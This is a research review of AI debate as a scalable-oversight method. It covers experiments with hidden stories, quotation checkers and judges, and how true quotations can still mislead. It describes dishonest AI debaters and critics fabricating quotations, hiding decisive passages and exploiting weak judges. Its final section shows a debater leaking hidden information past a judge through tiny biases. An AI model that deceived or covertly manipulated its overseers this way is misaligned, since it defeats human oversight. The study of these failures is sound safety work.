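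Two newer projects varied how much the debaters could argue. *When does debate help a weak judge?* used problems in code, logic and mathematics, with one model proposing a solution and a critic choosing whether to agree. The judge did just as well after reading the solution and the critic's opening speech as it did after further rebuttals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that replies can help when the judge is too weak to solve the problems itself. The critic learned to fabricate direct quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply to the critic, the weakened judge came close to the accuracy that the standard judge had reached without a reply.

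## How often judges were misled when quotations were checked

In hidden-passage experiments with a quotation checker, judges have chosen the false answer in one-eighth to one-quarter of debates. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts in the experiments that report exact figures.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 16% | 26% | – |
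| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 22% | 20% | – |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | Claude 2, after training | 22% | – | 33% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 24% | 46% | 52% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B) | GPT-4-Turbo, after training | 23% | 32% | – |

Every wrong verdict in a debate is a win for the dishonest debater, but in a consultancy the judge can also be wrong by disbelieving an honest consultant. If half the consultants are honest, and a judge accepts honest consultants with probability a and dishonest ones with probability b, the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b) / 2. A judge who always or never agrees with the consultant is therefore right 50% of the time.

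The debate and consultancy experiments both used the checker, so the gap between those two columns doesn't measure the checker's effect.

### Judges who could search the text

The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate, but they let the judge see the text. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and included one to three snippets from the story. The writers picked snippets by highlighting the text, so they could not invent one and no checker was needed.

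The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' snippets, and others also saw the snippets and the arguments. Judges who saw snippets could click on one to read it in context in the story, which a "verified" label doesn't let them do.

Parrish and colleagues report accuracy for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer. Judges with only the story got 62.5% to 70.2% right. With snippets as well, they got 72.3% to 74.0%. Judges with both snippets and arguments got 67.7% to 71.7%, slightly worse than with snippets alone in every group. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain this, since the median judge finished in under a minute. Some judges may have ignored the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 21 said they had stopped using the arguments, or never started, because they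 didn't trust them.

The debates may have failed to help because neither writer had answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, each with its own snippets. The study kept the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. The table shows their verdicts after the counter-arguments.

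| What the judge saw besides the story | Incentive to abstain | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | Weak | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets and arguments | Weak | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Snippets | Strong | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Snippets and arguments | Strong | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either incentive. This is some evidence against short debates helping readers who have the text, but not against checked quotations, because the snippets were genuine in every version. If anything, the single-turn experiment suggests that genuine quotations help. It is the closest human counterpart to Khan and colleagues' comparison of quotations with and without arguments, and its results point weakly in the same direction.

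### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate and consultancy were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Debate judges also needed less evidence, seeing 61% as much quoted text as consultancy judges. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility in a debate when the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to back up everything with quotations. Although the quotations were genuine, dishonest consultants still persuaded the judge 40% of the time, compared with 16% for dishonest debaters.

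With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, a difference well within chance. They were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant was dishonest, but only 74% of the time when it was honest. Apparently GPT-4 lied clumsily enough to give itself away, and it couldn't fully remove the judge's doubts when it was honest. It also engaged poorly with its opponent's arguments in debates. Judges rated it 1.6 for this on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

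Dishonest GPT-4 debaters misled judges more often (22%) than dishonest GPT-4 consultants did (13%). This shows that an opponent who replies badly may add little protection, even when all the quotations are genuine. The difference is not evidence that debate is dangerous with weak debaters, because the consultancy judges' suspicion also led them to reject many true answers.

The result for human debates is encouraging but not very secure. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy version only in June, so the participants differed somewhat between the two. Several debates also shared a story or question, which the significance test ignores, though the researchers ran further checks to allow for such problems. Judges were also overconfident when nearly certain, since the answers they rated at least 95% likely after a human debate were right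 only 88% of the time.

Most of these exchanges also weren't worth the time they took under the experiment's scoring rule, which gives an immediate guess −1. Judges of human debates did better than that, averaging −0.89, but the averages for human consultancy, GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy were worse, between −1.16 and −1.24.

### Model debaters and model judges

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment in which the judge was also a model and was trained alongside the debater, both starting from versions of Claude 2. Training used 1,586 QuALITY questions, and the test used 500 others. The debater was rewarded for persuading the judge, while the judge learned from the correct answers. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and to 77.7% after 50.

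Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge that saw the questions and answers without any arguments. It got 67.2% right before training and 67.0% after. The debate judge's improvement therefore did not come only from learning which answers QuALITY's writers tend to mark as correct. But because the blind judge already got about two-thirds of the questions right, debates had less room to improve accuracy, and they added only about 6 percentage points before training and 11 after. Radhakrishnan did not test consultancy for comparison. Using stronger debaters had no strong effect on accuracy, which Radhakrishnan attributes to the limits of the models of the time.

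In the largest human experiment, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations, and collected 953 judgments on 47 questions. The debaters and consultants were instances of GPT-4-Turbo. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Letting the judge question the debaters between rounds did not change accuracy.

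Without any arguments, people got 60% right, but on a separate batch of 24 questions. The 28-point gain is therefore approximate, since one batch may have been harder. The 88% figure looks more reliable, because accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92% in earlier trials with other questions, prompts, word limits and versions of GPT-4.

Judges in these debates were also right more often when they were confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. With six judges per question and votes weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate reached up to 98%. A designer who can leave some questions undecided, or use several judges, can therefore get well below the 12% error rate of a single judge.

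Model judges did worse. On the same 47 questions, GPT-4-Turbo was right about 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with neither. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 questions and debate again came out ahead. They also calculated how much of the judge's disadvantage debate removed:

(accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy with no help)

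For GPT-4-Turbo this was about 60%. A model that had read the story would still have been a much better judge.

When debaters and consultants chose the most persuasive from a larger set of drafts, or used a stronger model, judges of debates became more accurate. Judges of consultancies became less accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. This matters more for the future of debate than any single error rate, since designers want a method that still works when the debaters improve. The quotation checker was on in both cases, so it was evidently not enough to stop better persuasion from making judges less accurate when nobody argued back.

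### Other texts and trained debaters

The 2024 paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested whether these results extend beyond QuALITY. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In three "extractive" tasks, the debaters could quote from a text, a checker labelled their quotations, and the judge could see only the quoted parts of the text. The texts were QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, and expert explanations of very hard science questions.

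On the extractive tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and every judge except Gemma 7B was also more accurate with debate than with the question alone. On "closed" tasks, which have no text to quote, debate still led to higher accuracy than consultancy but was hardly better than the question alone. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini Pro 1.0 had no significant gain, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate than without it. The paper presents its accuracy figures as charts, so exact error rates aren't available for comparison.

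The same paper also shows that which protocol misleads judges less often depends on how often the model is wrong. The comparisons above assigned half of the consultants a false answer. When the model could instead choose which answer to defend, it picked the correct one on 88% of the extractive questions, so a judge who always agreed would have been right just as often. Under those conditions, judges were more accurate overall with a single consultant than with a debate. But they did much worse in the cases where the consultant had chosen wrongly, which are the cases that oversight is meant to catch.

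Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, much smaller than the GPT-4-Turbo judge. It first learned to imitate transcripts from earlier debates and then debated copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers used the judge's final confidence to estimate which was better. They then trained the model to make the higher-rated speech more likely. The debater was never given the correct answers during training.

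The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before self-play. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but their judge became no more accurate. These results agree with what Khan and colleagues found by selecting drafts, although the improvement in accuracy is small and comes from one type of question.

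### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have mostly stopped using hidden stories, and with them the simplest kind of check. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study of 507 people and a range of AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few lay people know, such as mirror life. The debaters had no private text, and the method did not include a check on what they cited. If a debater made up a supporting fact, only the opponent could expose it.

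The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic version, 41.3% of people chose the correct claim before the debate and 57.6% after it, consistent with 38 and then 53 people out of 92. People who talked to a single consultant didn't improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Even after debate, 42% of people chose the false claim, compared with 12% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

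We can't attribute the difference between those two numbers to the checker, because the studies also differed in their questions, debaters, forms of evidence and judges. Khan and colleagues' judges were trained and selected, and began with no opinion about the story, while many of Carro and colleagues' participants began with an incorrect opinion.

The AI judges in the 2026 study gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues didn't instil any beliefs beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the other two judges. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which wasn't quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of these judges already knew most of the answers, so there were more right answers for debate to overturn than wrong ones to correct.

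Other recent projects also don't use a text hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without private information helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematical reasoning and raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, whose debaters had no checking tools, found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary training from AI feedback. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closest to the older work, since its debaters drew on reference sources. The most informative error rates for checked quotations from a text the judge can't see still come from 2023 and 2024.

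### What the check itself contributed

Suppose A(opponent, checker) stands for the judge's accuracy with or without each of these safeguards. Michael and colleagues measured

A(yes, yes) − A(no, yes) = 84% − 74% = 10 percentage points,

which is the value of having an opponent when a checker is already in place. The value of the checker in a debate would be

A(yes, yes) − A(yes, no).

None of these studies measured A(yes, no), the accuracy of debates in which debaters quote the story and nobody checks the quotations. Comparing debate with no arguments can't isolate the effect of checking, because debate adds the opponent, the arguments, the quotations and the check all at once.

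Khan and colleagues' test of arguments alone can't show how much checking the quotations helped, because it removed the quotations as well as the check. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* takes that test as a sign that quote verification contributes more to accuracy than argument does. That conclusion is too strong, since the quotations might have helped nearly as much without the verification labels.

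The paper's own comparison of extractive and closed tasks can't isolate the effect of the quotation checker either. It includes one set of science questions in both forms, but in the extractive form the debaters also receive an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which gives them extra knowledge as well as something to quote.

The consultancy results show how well the checker works on its own, because there is no opponent. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, checked quotations from a single consultant helped very little, giving 54% accuracy against 48% with no help. Much of this was due to the judge, which Arnesen and colleagues point out agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge who nearly always agrees will be right about half the time, however good the evidence is. Human judges did better, at 78% against roughly 60%. But 40% of dishonest human consultants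 still succeeded, so the check is a weak defence by itself.

Arnesen and colleagues tried to find out what the opponent adds to the checker by building two versions of consultancy that lie between the usual one and debate. In one, separate consultants argue for the two answers, the judge scores each without seeing the other, and the researchers average the scores. In the other, the judge reads both consultants' arguments side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

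| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of accuracy that debate gained over consultancy came from judges hearing the case for both answers. At most two came from debaters replying to each other or from having trained against an opponent. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, as after two-turn debates. So the opponent seems to have helped mainly by showing the judge its own evidence, and hardly at all by exposing faults in the other side's case.

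This suggests how the checker could matter a great deal. If the judge decides mostly by comparing two sets of quotations, the correct answer will tend to win when the story contains better quotations for it. Without a checker, the dishonest debater could invent a quotation as good as any the honest debater finds, and the judge would learn nothing from comparing them. This explanation is plausible and fits the argument that a judge without a checker can do no better than guess against a perfect liar, but it remains a guess until somebody runs the debates without the checker.

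Such an experiment would be simple to set up. Researchers would run debates and consultancies with the same questions and the same freedom to quote, but the program would label quotations in only half of them. The debaters would have to know whether the labels were on, because a checker may help mainly by deterring them from inventing quotations.

The effect of turning off the quotation checker would depend heavily on the debaters. Models trained to be honest may seldom invent quotations, even when they could get away with it. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were mostly genuine, and they think this is probably one reason it debated better than the other models. With a debater like that, turning off the checker might change very little, and a designer could wrongly conclude that the checker was useless. A fair test would use debaters trained to win without a checker,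 so that they had every chance to learn that inventing quotations helps them win.

### Is a judge without the text a fair test?

A more basic objection is that researchers created the judge's weakness by hiding a document. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* calls such a judge "artificially" limited, because future AI systems will have more advantages over people than access to a text. The paper's extractive tasks confirm that a judge who can read the document reaches better verdicts than one who sees only a debate about it.

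The paper also says that supervisors of very capable systems probably won't have anything like a quotation checker. When a system proposes a new drug or a plan for a company, there may be no single document to check quotations against. On this view, the error rates were favourable because the judge had an unusually reliable tool and questions suited to it.

Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge for practical reasons. They had first tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. When GPT-4 played every role, debate lowered accuracy on nine of ten sets of questions compared with answering directly. When GPT-4 debated before the weaker Claude 2, it didn't improve Claude 2's accuracy either. They argue that a judge who already knows something about a question can ignore the debate, but a judge who hasn't read the story has to use it. Hiding the story also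 let them use the best available model as the judge. Weaker models were too easily swayed by trivial features of an argument.

Michael and colleagues give a better reason to care about the results. Many real questions involve far too much material for the judge to read, even though nobody is hiding it. A supervisor who needs an answer from ten thousand pages of records is in much the same position as a judge who may see only 3.5% of a story. In that kind of supervision, it is realistic to have both a document the judge can't read in time and a program that can search it.

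The practical case for hiding the text from judges has weakened since 2024, because Carro and colleagues found that debate measurably improved human judges' performance without any hidden text. Their results also show another way the hidden-passage test is easy. A judge who has never heard of the story has no opinion to defend, whereas many supervisors will start with a belief, and some of those beliefs will be false. Nobody has yet measured how well a verified quotation works on a judge who is already sure of the wrong answer.

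## How true quotations can still mislead

A dishonest debater can exploit judges' reliance on quotations without misquoting anything. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, every highlighted quotation came word for word from the story, yet dishonest debaters won about one debate in six.

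### Leaving out the decisive passage

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of several exchanges about the spy story "The Cool War". Pashkov, a Russian agent, sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own scheme, though it is tempting to answer, wrongly, that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

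One human consultant, who had to argue for the wrong answer, quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is genuine and seems conclusive. But later in the story, Pashkov leaves an invoice he stole from the Cubans in a stolen car. The Cubans are soon arrested and complain that "a fat little Russian" has framed them.

The consultant never mentioned the planted invoice or the complaint. The judge suspected something was missing and asked what evidence an advocate of the other answer would use. The consultant quoted part of a sentence about the arrest and said the case would be hard to make. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. After 11 speeches from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and said evidence might still be hidden.

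In a debate on the same question, the honest debater quoted the Cubans' complaint in the opening speech and the planted invoice in the third. The judge finished with 99% confidence in the correct answer. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the contrast, so the transcripts don't show how often it occurs. A checker is no help here because a dishonest consultant who is asked for contrary evidence can say there is none, a tactic the participants recommended to one another.

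### What selected quotations are worth

A small calculation shows how far selection can move a judge. Suppose a story contains ten passages that bear on a question, seven favouring answer A and three favouring answer B. The passages are independent, and each doubles the odds of the answer it favours. A judge who started with even odds and read all ten would reach 2⁷ / 2³, or 16 to 1 for A.

A consultant for B shows the judge the three passages that favour B. If the judge takes them at face value, each one doubles the odds, which rise from even to 8 to 1 for B. The judge is then 89% confident in B, although the full text favours A. In a debate where each side shows three passages, the quotations cancel out and the odds stay even. The opponent has prevented a serious error, but the judge still doesn't know that the text favours A, because the limit of three passages per side excluded four of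 A's.

A more careful judge would ask how likely the consultant was to find three such passages. If each passage doubles the odds, it is twice as likely to favour the right answer as the wrong one, so it favours the right answer with probability 2/3. When B is right, 99.7% of ten-passage stories contain at least three passages for B. When A is right, 70.1% of them still do. The three quotations should therefore move the judge only to

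0.997 / 0.701 ≈ 1.4 to 1

in favour of B, or 59% confidence.

| What the judge sees | Odds at face value | Odds allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Three quotations for B, from a consultant | 8 to 1 for B | 1.4 to 1 for B |
| Three quotations for each answer | Even | Even |
| Four for A and three for B, whose debater has no more | 2 to 1 for A | 16 to 1 for A |
| All ten passages | 16 to 1 for A | 16 to 1 for A |

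In the third row, the limit rises to four, but B's debater has only three passages to show. If the judge knows that there are ten relevant passages, and that debaters show every helpful passage they can, the other seven must favour A. The judge then learns as much from the missing fourth quotation as from reading the whole story. In real debates, the judge usually won't know how many relevant passages there are, and a debater who has run out of good ones can quote a weak one or repeat an old one.

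The calculation also assumes that all passages are equally strong. That suits questions where evidence builds up gradually, but not the Holt story, where the log entry about the excuse outweighs any number of lines about fever. The careful judge can still ask how easily a debater could have found a quotation like this if the answer were false. In a long story, suggestive lines are easy to find for almost any tempting answer, so they should count for little. A plain statement of a character's motive should count for more, because it is much harder to find one that supports a false answer.

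### Cutting a quotation off from its context

A debater can also quote the right part of the story but stop just before the words that matter. In "Muck Man", companies turn convicts into "changelings" by altering their bodies for work on other planets. The judge had to identify the main benefit of becoming a changeling. The correct answer is efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

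The consultant quoted the phrase "advantages of changeling bodies were greater", and the judge eventually asked for the text that followed. The consultant then quoted "Unfortunately for planetary development companies" and "High pay lured few", but left out the words between them, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The interface printed each quotation's position in the story, so the judge noticed a gap in the numbers. When the consultant supplied the missing words, the judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 60% to 90%.

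Position numbers are easy to add to a quotation checker. They show the judge where a debater has cut something, but not what the missing words were. This judge also needed patience, since the consultant made nine speeches before the judge decided. Michael and colleagues describe the success as untypical of consultancies.

An opponent can correct this kind of selective quotation much faster. In "Stalemate in Space", Evelyn deceives Perat, who can read minds. The debate was about why Perat trusts her, and the correct answer is that she has fooled him. The dishonest debater argued that he had read her true thoughts, and quoted a line in which he never takes "his probe from her mind". In the next speech, the honest debater quoted words that appear almost immediately after that line, "it was not too difficult to elude the probe", and the judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 35% to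 75%.

The honest debater lost anyway. The argument had moved on to who killed Evelyn's father, and the honest debater falsely claimed that another woman did it. The dishonest debater exposed the lie with genuine quotations, and the judge ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer. The killing is only loosely related to whether Perat had seen through Evelyn, but the judge treated proof about the killing as if it settled that question too.

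### Drawing a conclusion the words don't support

When GPT-4 debated itself about "The Cool War", both debaters quoted Pashkov's remark about disturbances near the United States. The dishonest debater presented it as proof that he wanted to harm the Americans, while the honest one called it a diversion that served his own plans. The judge pointed out that they were using the same quotation and asked each to explain why its interpretation was better, but the debaters mostly repeated themselves. After seven rounds, the judge called the debate circular and stopped. Its confidence in the correct answer had risen from 60% to 65%.

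The honest debater quoted the invoice in the stolen car, which should have been decisive. The dishonest debater quoted it too, and said that framing the Cubans added to the trouble near the United States, although Pashkov framed them in Stockholm. A capable opponent would have pointed this out. By then the judge had the relevant words and enough context, but still needed someone to explain why the words supported one answer and not the other.

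Quotations can also make a claim look supported when they contain no evidence for it. In a debate about the story "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the dishonest debater claimed that a woman called Starre owned an asteroid because her grandfather had bought it. The verified quotations in the opening speech were little more than names, such as "Saylor brothers" and "Mac", and the claim itself appeared only in the debater's own unverified prose. The argument had highlighted text throughout, but the honest debater pointed out that none of it linked the names to any facts. The judge asked for evidence of the purchase, received none, and ended with 99% confidence in the correct answer.

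The same dishonest debater made a more reasonable objection to the honest side's best quotation, in which Starre explains that small asteroids "belong to whoever happens to be on them". The debater replied that she was lying to avoid a marriage. Characters do lie, so the judge was right to ask for evidence of this too, but the debater had none.

### Framing and what the judge already believes

Even when both debaters quote relevant passages, the way one of them presents the story can change which passages the judge takes seriously. "The Avenger" opens with the narrator, Robert, describing how he killed a man named Peter, and then goes back in time. The judge has to decide what a reader finally understands about that opening scene. The correct answer is that Robert is torn between logic and feeling, and the wrong one is that cold logic has won him over completely.

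The honest debater quoted Robert from the opening scene: "A tear was trickling down my cheek." The dishonest debater retold the plot and quoted Robert, earlier in his life, calling himself "a being of logic". The judge complained that the honest side relied on early information, and stopped after one round with 70% confidence in the wrong answer. The tear appears early in the text, but it belongs to the scene the question asks about, which takes place after Robert's declaration. The interface listed quotations in page order, which can't correct a mistake like this and may encourage it.

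The order in which two answers appear can sway AI judges, even though it carries no information. Khan and colleagues showed each debate to their AI judges twice, swapping which answer came first. Some verdicts changed, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. Weaker judges changed their verdicts more often.

Human judges' existing beliefs may also affect how they read evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this without a debate. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew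 that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation.

That reasoning is partly sound, because if research exposes some wrong answers, finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. But over many questions, people who weighed their findings correctly would on average lose confidence in the wrong answers. These participants probably overestimated how likely their searches were to reveal a mistake. Half of them received research questions written by the model, and experts judged that only 39% of the questions they reviewed would point a layperson towards the correct answer. Participants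 who received the questions got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others, so the questions made no clear difference.

Twelve wrong answers on specialist subjects are a narrow basis for a general claim about bias, and nobody in this experiment argued for the other side. An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues came a little closer to debate. Some of its 192 participants could question an AI model and also read short arguments it had written for both answers. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for participants who could only question the model. Neither group beat the model alone, which got 75%. Recchia and colleagues caution that they did not test stronger protocols, such as debates with several turns.

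*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that true statements can produce false beliefs in AI readers. Hu and colleagues had AI agents select and arrange true fragments about real rumours so that other models would draw a false conclusion. They counted an attack as successful if each fragment was true by itself but together they made the false account seem more probable than the true one. Success rates reached 74.4% against proprietary models and 70.6% against open ones. Models specialised for reasoning were more susceptible, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a tendency to find causal links between unrelated facts. The misled models' conclusions then deceived other judges more than 60% of the time.

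This was closer to consultancy than to debate, because no opponent chose fragments to support the true account. The agents could also describe facts in vague or general terms, as long as the descriptions were true. An exact quotation check would prevent such rewording, but the agents could still choose which fragments to quote and in what order.

### Answers that no short quotation can show

Some true answers are hard to demonstrate with quotations, even when the honest debater chooses them well. Suppose a ship's log has 100 entries, 70 recording calm weather and 30 recording storms, and the question is whether the voyage was mostly calm. Each debater can quote several genuine entries, and the judge will learn only that the ship met both kinds of weather. To settle the question, the judge would need a count of the calm and stormy entries, which no single entry provides.

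Michael and colleagues raise a harder version of this problem. A debater may not be able to briefly explain knowledge that comes from a very large number of examples, such as an expert's trained intuition or a native speaker's sense of what sounds right, or may not be able to explain it at all. The stories they used could not test this, because judges could usually decide after seeing a few percent of the text. AI systems may have a lot of such knowledge, and a dishonest debater could exploit this by demanding that an opponent support a claim with a quotation that doesn't exist.

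Ideally, the judge of such a debate would stay near 50%. Michael and colleagues hope that asking judges for probabilities will let debate fail in this harmless way, but their judges were overconfident, which suggests that people don't always recognise when they haven't learned enough.

Sometimes the question itself is the problem. One question about a story called "Rx" asks for the specialties of two doctors. The honest and dishonest debaters had to defend the answers "blood, brain" and "unknown", but both had access to a passage that gives the specialties as medicine and surgery. One debater quoted it in the first speech. The quotation was genuine and relevant, and it showed that both answers were wrong. The debaters then argued about what the question writer had in mind.

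### How often each problem contributed to an error

Both teams read the exchanges that human judges got wrong and recorded what contributed to each mistake. Khan and colleagues examined 161 wrong judgments out of 953. Michael and colleagues had far fewer, about 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so a single case changes their percentages by about four points. The columns add up to more than 100% because one mistake could have several causes. A dash means the team reported no figure for that cause.

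| Contributing cause | Khan and colleagues, debates | Khan and colleagues, consultancies | Michael and colleagues, debates | Michael and colleagues, consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used evidence poorly | 67% | 13% | 46% | 20% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% | – | 52% |
| Honest side didn't answer the opponent properly | 26% | – | 21% | 0% |
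| Judge missed or misread something | 25% | 11% | 38% | 20% |
| Intuition misled the judge | 5% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | – | – | 25% | 8% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% | – | – |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 14% | 4% | 4% | 8% |

Omission is the main problem in consultancies. Khan and colleagues found that dishonest consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that would have proved it wrong.

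Debates also often lacked the decisive passage, but for a different reason. Khan and colleagues often found that the honest debater had overlooked a line in the story that clearly established the correct answer or refuted the opponent. Honest debaters also wasted space by repeating quotations from earlier rounds.

These percentages cover only debates that the honest debater lost. Honest debaters may have chosen quotations just as badly in many debates that they won, so we can't tell from the percentages how much a poor choice raises the risk of losing. The researchers also knew the correct answer when they read the transcripts, which can make an overlooked passage look more obvious than it would have to someone searching a long story for it.

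### What better debaters would fix

Better quoting by the honest side could have reduced the error rate at most from 12% to about 4% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, and from 16% to about 8% in that by Michael and colleagues. These limits assume that better evidence would have led the judge to the right answer in every debate in the first row of the table, but many of those debates had other problems too. A more skilful honest debater would also answer the opponent more directly, which would probably have mattered more than another quotation in the GPT-4 debate about Pashkov.

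But a method that trains better honest debaters will also train better dishonest ones. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, in which case part of the judges' success came from weak opposition. Stronger AI debaters made judges more accurate, which suggests that the honest side gains more from skill, at least with these stories and at the skill levels researchers have tried. This may not hold for more skilled debaters.

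More rounds of debate don't make up for a debater's lack of skill. Khan and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo debate for up to six rounds and found that the strongest AI judge stayed about as accurate as after one or two, while weaker judges got worse. They suspect that the dishonest side gained from the extra rounds because the honest side was failing to find its best quotations.

A more skilled honest debater helps less when the judge overlooks a clear argument or trusts a false intuition. Michael and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for some of these errors, which is to make judges wait for another round if they want to stop after the first or have just changed their minds. That would have given the honest debater in "The Avenger" a chance to explain when the tear was shed. Better debaters can help only a little when no short passage shows the answer, since the evidence they need may not fit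 within the limit. In consultancy, greater skill makes the problem worse, because a more skilled dishonest consultant is better at hiding the contrary passage.

### Correct verdicts with a second message

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater who defends the right answer, reports accurately and deserves to win can still choose what else the judge learns. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, the debater can prove that it is with evidence chosen to also suggest that the owners neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict about safety but also forms a belief about blame that nobody has debated. The result concerns this side information and does not show that accurate reports lead to wrong verdicts.

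Holland and colleagues give the debater two goals. Φ measures success at the official task, which is winning the debate, and Ψ measures success at a hidden goal. The debater maximises

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the weight on the hidden goal, while keeping the expected value of Φ above some acceptable level. In their main example, Ψ is the amount of information that the judge's view of the debate reveals about a hidden yes-or-no fact Q, beyond what the question already reveals.

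Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a mathematical protocol in 2024 for debates about a long computation with random steps. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next bit will be 1. The opponent can challenge any report, and the judge then estimates the probability from repeated samples. The report fails if it differs from the judge's estimate by 1/(4d) or more, where d grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors.

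The debater can add a small amount Δ to every report if Q is true and subtract it if Q is false. Holland and colleagues prove that this barely affects the chance of winning if Δ is below 1/(16d). Each change is too small to fail the test individually, but over T steps, the information revealed about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off.

This channel is slow. The smallest d the theorems cover is 150, so a nudge must stay below 1/2,400 to be safe, and Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. A debater using ordinary language could convey far more with one well-chosen quotation, as in the bridge example, but the theorems don't cover debates in prose.

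As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single one. The judge takes the last N rounds and averages the differences between the debater's reports and the judge's own estimates, keeping their signs. The challenge succeeds if the average differs from zero by at least

1 / (4d√N).

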